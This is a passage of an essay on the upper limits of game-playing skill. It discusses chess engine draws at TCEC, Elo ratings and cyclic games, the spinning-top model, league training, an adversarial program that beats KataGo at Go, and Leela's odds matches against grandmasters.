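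Higher tension is a change in style that doesn't by itself show strength. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce more than professionals do. For evidence of better play, Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked exposure to AI with higher-quality and more novel moves, and also with players settling on fewer patterns. In their own comparison of errors in balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while engines' rates seem to stay low, which suggests that this is where humans are still weakest. Shin's plan of settling the board early and avoiding fights kept him out of such positions for most of the two games he won.

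## Draws and the upper limit of skill

Two people who know noughts and crosses well will draw every game they play, and either would also draw against the strongest possible program, because a careful player can always avoid losing. The same is probably true of chess, though chess is vastly harder to play without mistakes. If so, even a perfect player could do no better than draw against a good enough opponent.

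### The value of a game

In a game with two players, no chance and no hidden information, every position has a value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. We can find this value by working backwards from finished games, whose results we know. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is drawn if no move wins but at least one leads to a draw, and otherwise it is lost. Repeating this step back to the starting position gives the value of the whole game.

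Anyone with some patience can work out that noughts and crosses is a draw if both sides play perfectly. In 2007, after years of computing, a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer showed that checkers is also a draw. Nobody has solved chess, and computers have tabulated exact results only for positions with at most seven pieces. Most experts have believed since at least 1889 that White's advantage of moving first is too small to force a win.

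If the starting position is a draw, a defender who always keeps the draw scores at least half a point against anybody. If the defender does this in a fraction q of games, the opponent's expected score is at most 1 − q/2. With q = 0.9, that is 0.55, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 35 points. A perfect player would therefore look only slightly better than a defender who makes a losing mistake in one game out of ten.

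### Draws between the best engines

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a superfinal, a 100-game match between the two best engines. In *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available*, Noomen (2021), who selects the superfinal's openings, describes two matches that the engines Leela and Stockfish played outside TCEC. In the first, they started from the normal position and chose all their own moves, and they drew all 100 games. In the second, they started from fairly balanced openings. Each engine won two games, and they drew the other 96.

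Engines traditionally measure an advantage in pawns, and TCEC puts White's advantage in the starting position at +0.15 to +0.20. Noomen found that openings Leela evaluated below +0.30 were almost certain to end in a draw. So one side in chess can be slightly better and still have no realistic way to win.

TCEC's organisers think that closely matched top engines would draw nearly 90 per cent of their games from unbiased openings. They object both because audiences get bored and because so many draws leave the title to luck. If 95 games out of 100 are draws, an engine might become champion by winning three games and losing two. They therefore impose unbalanced openings, in which one side starts with a clear advantage. The superfinal uses 50 openings, and each engine plays both sides of each.

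The bias has become extreme. Most openings for Season 28, in 2025, had evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, which Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes as "on the edge of a win and a draw". Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in that superfinal, according to *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* by Chessdom, which organises TCEC. The results below come from the list of title wins in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, and the last column applies the Elo formula to the scores.

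| Season | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (2018) | Komodo | 29 | 62 | 9 | 60–40 | 70 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53–47 | 21 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

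The number of draws fell from 81 in Season 14 to 36 in Season 29, most likely because of the openings. The engines became stronger over these years, which on its own should have produced more draws.

### What a 53-point gap means

Suppose two engines play an opening twice, once with each colour, and it favours White so heavily that Black can draw but never win. Engine A wins with White with probability a, and engine B with probability b. A's expected total over the pair of games is 1 + (a − b)/2. If the opening is too balanced, a and b are both near 0 and both games are drawn. If it is too lopsided, a and b are both near 1 and each engine wins once. Either way the pair ends 1–1 and the better engine gains nothing. Sadler, in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, counts seven pairs in which White won both games, so 14 decisive games left the difference between the engines' scores unchanged.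 An edge in skill affects the score most when the opening lies between these extremes, and the organisers now look for such openings.

In Season 28, if the favoured side won every decisive game, Stockfish won 36 of its 50 games from the better side (72 per cent) and Leela won 21 (42 per cent). That is a large difference in the ability to win good positions and save bad ones, but it gave Stockfish 1.15 points per pair of games, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 53 points.

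Season 20 comes close to an experiment on this, because Noomen arranged the openings from least to most biased. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports that Stockfish and Leela had won five games each after 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three. The results of the same two engines imply no gap in the first part of the match and a gap of about 70 rating points in the last. Chance could explain the difference, since equal engines would produce a split at least that favourable to Stockfish in twelve decisive games about 7 per cent of the time. But Sadler saw the same pattern in Season 19, when the score was level as late as game 51 and Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced.

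A rating gap between top engines therefore depends on the starting positions as well as on the engines. From the normal starting position, two engines 53 points apart in a superfinal might draw every game. There may still be plenty of room for greater skill to improve results, as some people argue from engine ratings, but part of that room exists because the organisers start games from positions that are less likely to be drawn.

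### How far engines are from perfect chess

Nobody can test an engine against a perfect player, so every estimate of the ceiling rests on a guess about the result. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, puts perfect play no higher than 3500 or 3600. His intuitive argument is that slightly randomised versions of the champion programs of the time could score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any strategy. Under the Elo formula, scores of 10 and 15 per cent correspond to deficits of 382 and 301 points. TCEC then rated Stockfish at 3226, which puts the ceiling at about 3530 to 3610. As support, Regan could point to Stockfish's match with AlphaZero, in which it drew almost three-quarters of the games despite playing under a handicap.

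The estimate's weak point is the guess of 10 to 15 per cent. The guess is plausible because a program needs only an occasional draw to score that much, but results against existing opponents cannot establish that it would do so against every possible opponent. The estimate also changes whenever the engines improve. If a current engine drew half its games against perfect play and lost the rest, it would score 25 per cent, which would put the ceiling 191 points above its current rating.

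Regan's estimate is hard to compare with newer ratings because each rating list sets its own level. Regan considered TCEC's level closer to the human scale than CCRL's, for example. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives a rating of 3558 for the best program in July 2020, but that rating comes from the Swedish list, so it doesn't show that the program had nearly reached Regan's ceiling. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. Frederic Friedel, in ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects a ceiling of roughly 4000.

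Weaker assumptions give much higher bounds. Suppose every position offers three sensible moves, at least one of which keeps the draw, and a player picks among the three at random for 40 moves. On average, he plays a faultless game by luck at least once in 3^40 tries, or about 12 billion billion, so he is rated at most about 7,750 points below perfect play. Carlsen is surely better than this player, so perfect play can't be rated above roughly 10,600. Hardly anyone would expect the true figure to be near that, but assumptions this weak don't rule it out.

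The draw rate is an unreliable guide to the upper limit of skill. Draws become more common as players get stronger, and a straight line through the rates for humans and engines reaches 100 per cent at around 5,200 points. *The rating of a perfect player*, a post on a chess forum, explains why frequent draws are not a sign of near-perfect play. A 72-point rating lead might come from 55 wins, 10 draws and 35 losses in a hundred games between weak players, or from 25 wins, 70 draws and 5 losses between engines. Players rated around 2700 already draw often with each other, yet the top engines score close to 100 per cent against them.

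The same caution applies to Noomen's 100 draws, because both engines could have overlooked the same winning attempts. These draws are still better evidence than draws between grandmasters, since the two engines have quite different designs and neither won a game.

Perfect play also has no single rating. Cohen points out in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess* that the only objective values of a position are win, draw and loss. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, however easy or difficult the problem it sets the opponent. A perfect player that chose among those moves at random would never lose, but it might beat grandmasters less often than Stockfish does. Another perfect player could choose the moves its opponents handle worst. The two would have different ratings, so anyone estimating the upper limit has to specify which player they mean.

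### Go without draws

In Go, komi normally includes half a point, so one side must win. With perfect play, either Black or White would therefore win from the starting position, although nobody has proved which. A slightly worse side in chess can still draw, but Go has no such margin. A lead of half a point at the end counts as much as a lead of 50, so KataGo's small advantage per move is enough to win games without a handicap.

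Players can't use draw rates to find the upper limit of skill in Go, so they measure the distance to perfect play in handicap stones. According to an old saying, a top professional would need three stones against God. Shin Jin-seo seems to need two or three against KataGo, so if the saying is right, KataGo is within about a stone of perfect play. But the saying is folklore, and KataGo still makes some very large mistakes, because it has a blind spot that lets much weaker players beat it. It could well be several stones short of perfect play on the full 19×19 board, and nobody has a good way to check.

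On the 9×9 board, which beginners often use, programs are much closer to a complete answer. KataGo's 9×9 opening books store its evaluations of millions of positions, using a whole-number komi so that games can end in draws. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition with about 70 per cent more data than the 2024 edition. The great majority of opening lines that the old edition rated as draws remained draws. For many inferior moves, the estimated win probability moved still closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Some evaluations changed from a win to a loss, but only relatively deep in the lines, and according to the post, the new edition is not known to have refuted any major opening.

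Much more computation changed the details but not the main lines, as we would expect near the upper limit of skill. This isn't a proof like the one for checkers. KataGo produced both editions, so any mistake it makes consistently could appear in both. One move also changed from looking clearly worse to being a possible draw, a result the author still regards as fragile.

### Defenders who make mistakes

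The starting position in chess is, as far as anyone knows, a draw with best play, so humans who lose to Stockfish in an even game lose because they don't find the moves that keep the draw. How much the upper limit of skill helps the weaker side depends on how reliably that side plays those moves.

A simple model shows how reliable a defender must be to draw against a perfect opponent. Suppose the defender must find a drawing move at 40 points in the game, has the same chance of success each time, and loses the game after any failure.

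| Chance of finding a drawing move each time | Chance of drawing the game | Perfect player's expected score | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 52% | 14 |
| 99% | 67% | 67% | 120 |
| 95% | 13% | 94% | 465 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 99% | 850 |

A defender who gets nine out of ten of these decisions right is about as far below the perfect player as Carlsen's record rating is below the best engines. Only a defender who almost never fails keeps the perfect player's advantage small. Real games are more forgiving in some ways, since many positions have several drawing moves and a slightly inferior move usually still holds the draw.

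Drawn positions are also less forgiving because the stronger player influences how hard the defender's decisions are. Cohen notes that an ordinary engine evaluates a position by its chances against an opponent as strong as itself, and that the best move against a fallible opponent may differ. A program that looks for such moves can make the defender less likely to hold the draw, even while the position remains theoretically drawn. Leela Odds, a version of Leela trained to play humans while missing pieces, even wins from objectively lost positions.

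## Whether playing strength lies on a single scale

A program that chooses moves to make play difficult for one kind of opponent may do worse against another kind. Elo ratings can't capture this because they rate every player on a single scale.

### Transitive, additive and cyclic games

In this part of game theory, a "game" often means a table of win rates among a particular set of players, so chess can be a different kind of game for different groups of players. The definitions below follow *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023).

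- A game is transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C.
- A game is additive if rating leads add up. If A's results against B match a lead of 100 points and B's results against C match a lead of 150, then A's results against C match a lead of 250.
- A game is fully cyclic if all the players can stand in a circle in which each usually beats the next.

Every additive game is transitive, but a transitive game need not be additive. The Elo formula assumes that the game is additive.

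Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens when this assumption fails completely. Suppose three players each stick to one sign:

| Player | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Three players can form a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If all three meet equally often, each wins as much as it loses, so their ratings settle at the same value. The rating formula then predicts 50 per cent for every pairing, although each result is certain, and collecting more games doesn't correct the prediction.

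An uneven schedule makes the ratings worse. Hamilton and colleagues prove that in any game that isn't additive, the players' final ratings depend on how often each pair meets. In a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors where the favoured sign wins only 75 per cent of the time, its advantage is equivalent to a lead of 191 points. If Rock and Scissors never meet, Paper ends up 191 points above Rock, and Scissors 191 points above Paper. The formula then gives Scissors an expected score of 90 per cent against Rock, although Rock would win 75 per cent of their games.

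### What ratings leave unexplained

Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), separate the part of a win-rate table that ratings can explain from the part they can't. They first convert each win rate into the rating lead that would produce it. A player's rating is then their average lead over everyone in the table, counting a lead of zero over themselves. The predicted lead for each pairing is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic remainder is the actual lead minus the predicted lead.

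In the example below, A's rating is +150 (the average of 0, 300 and 150), B's is 0 and C's is −150.

| Pairing | Win rate | Actual lead | Lead predicted by ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 85% | +300 | +150 | +150 |
| B against C | 85% | +300 | +150 | +150 |
| C against A | 30% | −150 | −300 | +150 |

The remainder looks like rock-paper-scissors. A does 150 points better against B than the ratings predict, B does 150 points better against C, and C does 150 points better against A. Elo can reproduce a table exactly only if the actual leads around every circle of three players add up to zero, and here they add up to 450.

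But in this example A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no actual cycle. The game is transitive but not additive. A cyclic remainder therefore doesn't prove that any players' results form a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) uses a neural network to find a different split, in which a transitive game has no cyclic part.

Elo ranks the players correctly in this example, but Bertrand and colleagues show that it can get the order wrong even in a fully transitive game. They describe a game in which player 1 beats each of the others slightly more often than not, and player 2 beats player 3 nearly every time. Suppose those win rates are 55 and 95 per cent. Over an equal number of games against each opponent, player 1 then averages 55 per cent, while player 2 averages 70 per cent (45 against player 1 and 95 against player 3). Elo rates player 2 about 77 points above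 player 1 because player 2 beats the weak player 3 more reliably. It therefore predicts that player 1 will win 39 per cent of games between the two, though player 1 wins 55 per cent.

The method gives each player a second number, called consistency. One player's effective lead over another is then the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies. A very consistent player wins more often against weaker opponents but loses more often to stronger ones. With this extra number, the method ranks all three players correctly.

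### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing playing strength and width representing the number of cycles among players of that strength. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There are few cycles among the very weakest players, because few ways of playing lose to everything else. At middling strength, many styles are about equally good on average and form cycles. At the highest levels, few good styles remain and skill decides most games.

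"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has enormous cycles, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof imagines players who each fill half of the board with stones, in an order that encodes the player's identity. After 360 moves, both players know whom they are facing. They look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and the designated loser resigns. Since the table can contain any results, it can contain a cycle of at least 2^1000 players. No human would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how often cycles arise between players who are trying to win.

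To test whether playing strength lies on a single scale, researchers built about 2,000 simple programs per game and removed those with identical results, which left roughly 1,000. Most of the programs used a form of minimax search that looked up to nine moves ahead and moved at random when it found no answer. Others used Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. Some searched for losing moves, so that the sample included very weak players. Each program played every other one twice, once moving first and once second.

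"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" measured cycles in two ways. It counted the rock-paper-scissors triples that each program belonged to, and it sorted the programs into Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the programs in an equilibrium mix, which no program in the sample can beat on average. Removing those programs and finding a new equilibrium among the rest gives the second cluster, and so on. In a transitive game every cluster contains a single program, while rock, paper and scissors all belong to one cluster. A large cluster therefore means that the equilibrium mix at that level needs many different styles of play.

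Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in all nine real games they tested: noughts and crosses, a version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. They did not find it in Blotto, in which each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and wins the fields where they have more. The clusters in Blotto kept growing towards the top, because a player who favours any particular arrangement can be countered. A three-card poker game gave a similar result. A general deciding where to send troops faces a problem closer to Blotto than to Connect Four, although Czarnecki and colleagues regard Blotto and the poker game as games for theorists.

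The nine successes are weaker evidence about superhuman play than they appear. In noughts and crosses, a nine-move search reaches the end of the game, so the strongest programs in the sample do play perfectly. Results from Go on a 4×4 board give little indication of how close to perfect a program's play must be before the cycles disappear on a 19×19 board. The StarCraft data come from the 900 agents produced in training AlphaStar, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape partly reflects how DeepMind made those agents. The later agents all trained to beat the early ones, so the early ones look as if they were designed to lose.

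### Tests on human players

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in human games. The researchers collected over a billion games from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 a month from Lichess. Both measures of cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. Most players' ratings also fall in this range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest players get stuck there because they have to learn to counter so many different styles.

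The method makes this conclusion doubtful. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by rating and treated each group as one player, which averages away most of the individual styles that would produce a cycle. Neighbouring groups are also nearly equal in strength, so chance can reverse which one comes out ahead and create an apparent cycle. Where two groups had played no games against each other, the researchers filled in the score that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions never contain cycles, and such missing results are likely to be most common at the extremes, where there are fewest players. The filled-in scores could therefore make the top and bottom look narrow even if they weren't.

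Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the same method to Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the same shape. They had only about 10,000 human games, so gaps in the table are an even bigger concern. Their test of three successive versions of a self-taught program is more direct. In at least 100 games per pairing, the first version beat the second 62 per cent of the time and the second beat the third 54 per cent of the time. The third result is 63 per cent, presumably for the third version against the first. (The text credits this win to the second version, which would contradict the first result.)

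This may not be a true cycle, because the second version won only 54 per cent of its games against the third, and a player no better than its opponent would do at least that well in 100 games about a quarter of the time. But Elo clearly fails here, because it assumes that leads add up. On that assumption, the other two results imply that the third version should beat the second about 74 per cent of the time, and it won only 46 per cent.

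Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players instead of rating groups. They used 4.7 million Lichess games and 1.7 million StarCraft games, and kept only pairs of players who had met many times. Among chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. The StarCraft results looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games, which fits the common view that StarCraft has more counter-strategies. The chess result doesn't contradict the study by Sanjaya and colleagues, because everyone in the chess sample was rated at least 2200, well above the range where that study found most cycles.

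### League training

Cycles are a practical problem for self-play. A program that plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again, beating its previous version each time without getting better. Bertrand and colleagues cite AlphaStar's developers, who found that programs trained by self-play in StarCraft tend to lose the ability to beat earlier strategies.

Developers often respond by continuing to train a program against old opponents. According to Li and colleagues, the original AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen past versions of itself, while AlphaZero trained against its latest version. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against earlier ones.

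AlphaStar's league trained its main agents to beat the whole range of opponents, including frozen copies of past versions. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses, some in the current main agents and others across the league. The main agents then had to learn to defend against whatever the exploiters found. An exploiter did not need to be a good all-round player. Even one that won with a single odd trick was useful, because it kept that trick in the training games.

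Czarnecki and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this can work. If the training opponents include a complete Nash cluster, any new program that beats every one of them must belong to a higher cluster. Rock, paper and scissors form one such cluster, so a move that beat all three would belong to a higher one. They also simulated training with populations of different sizes. Training with small populations cycled, but above a critical size it reached the strongest programs in almost all the real games.

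Nobody can list every style of play in a game as large as StarCraft, so a league covers only the weaknesses that its exploiters find. Li and colleagues' Xiangqi program, JiangJun, trained against a mixture of its own past versions and won 99.41 per cent of its games against people on the messaging app WeChat. An opponent trained specifically to beat JiangJun won 8.41 per cent of the time. Such an opponent won far more often, 25.53 per cent of the time, against a program trained by ordinary self-play, but 8.41 per cent is still about fourteen times the share of games that JiangJun failed to win against people.

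### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Researchers have trained a Go program that usually beats superhuman versions of KataGo but loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle despite their very different levels of general skill. This is unexpected under the spinning-top model, which suggests that programs as strong as KataGo should have little trouble with cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search and a good network start a Go program high on the spinning top, where simple self-play is enough.

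For Go, this rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Nash clusters require only that a higher cluster is better as a whole, so they can accommodate the result, but a player's cluster then depends on who else is in the sample. In a sample of KataGo, the weak program and an amateur, all three belong to the top cluster because they form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. If we add a professional who beats both the amateur and the weak program but loses to KataGo, the amateur drops out of the top cluster. If we remove the weak program instead, the remaining players can be ranked by strength without any cycles.

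Which cycles appear therefore depends on which players are sampled. Before researchers built the weak program, results among ordinary Go players and programs gave little sign of this cycle. The weak program's rating would also depend on its opponents. If it played only KataGo and won nine games out of ten, it would be rated 382 points above KataGo, but if it played only amateurs, it would be rated below them.

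A defender of the spinning top can reply that KataGo is still some way below the point, which represents perfect play. KataGo must be below it, since a perfect player can't lose a two-game match in which each side moves first once, and so can't be part of such a cycle. But KataGo is far better than every human, which shows that cycles can still occur at that level, so the width of the top just below perfection matters.

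KataGo's rating predicts its results well against opponents who try to play good Go, but poorly against one that has trained only to beat KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this. They warn that training can produce very weak strategies that still beat the intended target, and that cycles may affect learning programs more than people.

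## Odds chess: how much material makes up for a gap in skill

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces to give a weaker opponent a real chance of winning. A fair handicap measures how much material offsets the gap in skill.

This old custom entered the argument about AI after Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In 2023, titotal answered that he could beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, if he started with an extra queen.

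### titotal's games against Stockfish

titotal removed pieces from Stockfish 14's side of the board on Lichess and set the program to its highest level, at which it thought for one second per move. His own Lichess rating in rapid games was 1600. The last column below converts his results into performance ratings for Stockfish on that scale.

| Stockfish's handicap | titotal's results | Stockfish's performance rating |
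|---|---|---|
| Queen | won 9 games out of 10 | 1220 |
| Two bishops | won about half | 1600 |
| Rook | won about 2 per cent | 2280 |
| Knight | lost every game | too high to measure |

His plan was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides trade all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and the program has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

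Rook odds were far harder than two-bishop odds, although the usual values put them only one point apart. titotal lost about 20 games before he drew one, and played about 30 more before he won. He explains that a rook stands in the corner and does little until late in the game, so he was effectively playing the opening with equal material. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run a family of odds-playing programs, quantifies this in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, he values a knight in the starting position at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Two bishops are therefore worth 7, nearly as much as a queen.

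titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. He added that his games tell us very little about what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict with an AI.

### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment because it chooses moves as if the other side will always find the best reply. This works well in an even position, but in a lost one it misses most of the practical chances, since no trap works against a perfect reply.

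Suppose a program that is a queen down can choose between two moves. The quiet move gives it an expected score of 0.05 whatever the opponent does. The trap gives it 0.01 if the opponent finds the one good reply and 0.6 otherwise. A program that assumes the best reply values the trap at 0.01 and plays the quiet move. But the trap is better against anyone who would miss the good reply more than about 7 per cent of the time, as an amateur surely would. titotal partly recognised this problem when he suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by deliberately picking positions that titotal would find difficult.

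Joshi (2025) tested the effect directly in *Search-contempt*. He had Leela give queen odds to a fixed opponent and varied the number of positions Leela searched before each move. He then repeated the test with search-contempt, his own modified search.

| Positions searched per move | Leela's wins, ordinary search | Leela's wins, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
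| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela eventually got worse at giving odds as it searched more positions. A deep enough search finds the refutation of each trap, so the program stops setting traps and plays like a normal engine. The best search limit was around 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

Joshi's search treats the opponent's moves differently from the program's own. At first it examines the opponent's replies in the normal way, spending more visits on those that look good. After a set number of visits, it fixes each reply's share of the visits and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions. If a natural but losing reply has received three of the first five visits, the search keeps picking it 60 per cent of the time, even after deeper analysis shows that it loses. The program can then search longer for its own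 best move without assuming that the opponent sees as far ahead. According to Joshi, the change added about 150 rating points against humans online.

### How the Leela odds programs learned

The first odds-playing version of Leela appeared on Lichess around the start of 2024. It used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were much weaker. Sadler notes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than maintaining tension. A program may even have to give up another pawn or two to create chances.

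Contempt alone made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* puts the program's rapid strength at about 1800 on the Lichess scale when missing a queen, and at 2500 to 2650 when missing a rook. These ratings are nearly 600 points above Stockfish's performance against titotal at queen odds, and 200 to 400 points above it at rook odds. The comparison is rough because titotal played few games, but it suggests that his results reflected a weakness in Stockfish's approach as well as the value of a queen.

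Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary networks' play still got worse quickly as the developers removed more material. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still on the board. Such positions hardly ever arise in self-play, so the network had little chance to learn about them.

The developers therefore began to train networks for particular handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from knight-odds games between the contempt version of Leela and a program that imitates strong human players. Kaufman says each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and would have needed millions if training had not started from a strong existing network. The human-imitating programs used as opponents included Maia, a set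 of networks trained on human games at particular rating levels.

Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network learns to associate one colour with odds play and the other with human play. The search can then exploit this model of human players in general by looking for moves that humans are likely to miss.

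The programs also avoid even trades, the opposite of titotal's plan. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He thinks this holds against any opponent, human or not. In his tests, the odds programs do far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games. He expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines.

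### Results against strong players

The table lists the main matches. Time controls give the minutes for the whole game plus the seconds added per move. All the programs are versions of Leela except Komodo Dragon, an older engine.

| Date | Human side | Program lacks | Time control | Points, program–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before late 2024 | Grandmasters, three matches against Komodo Dragon | Knight | Rapid | 7–14 |
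| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 3+2 in 6 of 10 games | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 in 10 of 14 games | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
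| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Most of these reports come from people who work on the programs and want them to look good. But the Leela games were played in public on Lichess, so outsiders can check them.

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so their matches show what the specialised network added. Navara played an ordinary network that used contempt and scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Nine months later, Liang played the specialised network and scored 2 out of 10 at the same speed. The difference between these scores corresponds to about 430 rating points, though chance could account for a good part of that in so few games. In the remaining games of their matches, each man scored 2.5 out of 4.

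Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, was the first to play Leela at knight odds with classical thinking time. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Kaufman's account, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The organisers then increased Leela's search from 20,000 positions per move to 30,000, which took about a second and a half, and Leela scored 3 points from the remaining five games. It drew the last game from a losing endgame.

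The day after that match ended, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to the same program by 8.5–0.5. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura, playing at the same speed, won his first game but later lost ten in a row and finished with one win and two draws in sixteen games. His score of 12.5 per cent was still good compared with that of other players from the world's top 50, who had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against that version, with no wins.

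Nakamura then played fourteen games at rook odds and expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. He won two, drew five and lost seven, even though he had the first move in eight of them. The result is less surprising on Kaufman's piece values, by which rook odds gave him only about one pawn more than knight odds.

### Why longer games favour the human

Benjamin beat a program that crushed Caruana, a much stronger player, because Benjamin had an hour for each game and Caruana had three minutes. A program that starts in a lost position can't win or even draw unless its opponent makes mistakes, and people make fewer mistakes when they have more time to think. Extra time helps the program much less, because it moves almost instantly anyway and its ordinary search gets worse at giving odds if it goes too deep.

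The early results at knight odds followed this pattern. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated the contempt version's strength on the Lichess scale at about 2800 in rapid and 3000 in blitz. In bullet games at 1+1, the program won 178 and drew 2 against players who averaged 2560. So anyone who can beat the program in long games would have an even match against it at some shorter time control. Kaufman guesses that this would be about 10+5 for Nakamura at knight odds.

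At queen odds, the fair time control is even shorter. Between 12 November 2024 and late January 2025, Leela played 446 one-minute games without its queen against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman's figures in the Benjamin discussion indicate that the best humans needed only one extra second per move, or two minutes on the clock instead of one, to come out ahead.

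Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, thinks fast games prove nothing because it is far too easy to make silly errors at such speeds. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) asks for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that strong players won't play long games for small prizes, and that undetected cheating is more likely in longer games. Kaufman accepts that a program's performance rating would be several hundred points lower at long time controls. He also says that people lose partly through single blunders and partly because the program gradually outplays them, although at full queen odds there is usually a fairly obvious blunder.

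Whittington's objection is a good reason not to treat Caruana's 8.5–0.5 score as a measure of a knight's value, but it doesn't apply to the games in Jerusalem.

### Classical games at rook odds

On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela at 90+30, with prize money for wins and draws. Seventeen of them played at rook odds. The players mostly used real boards and entered their moves online. Leela ran on home computers at blitz speed, with up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card.

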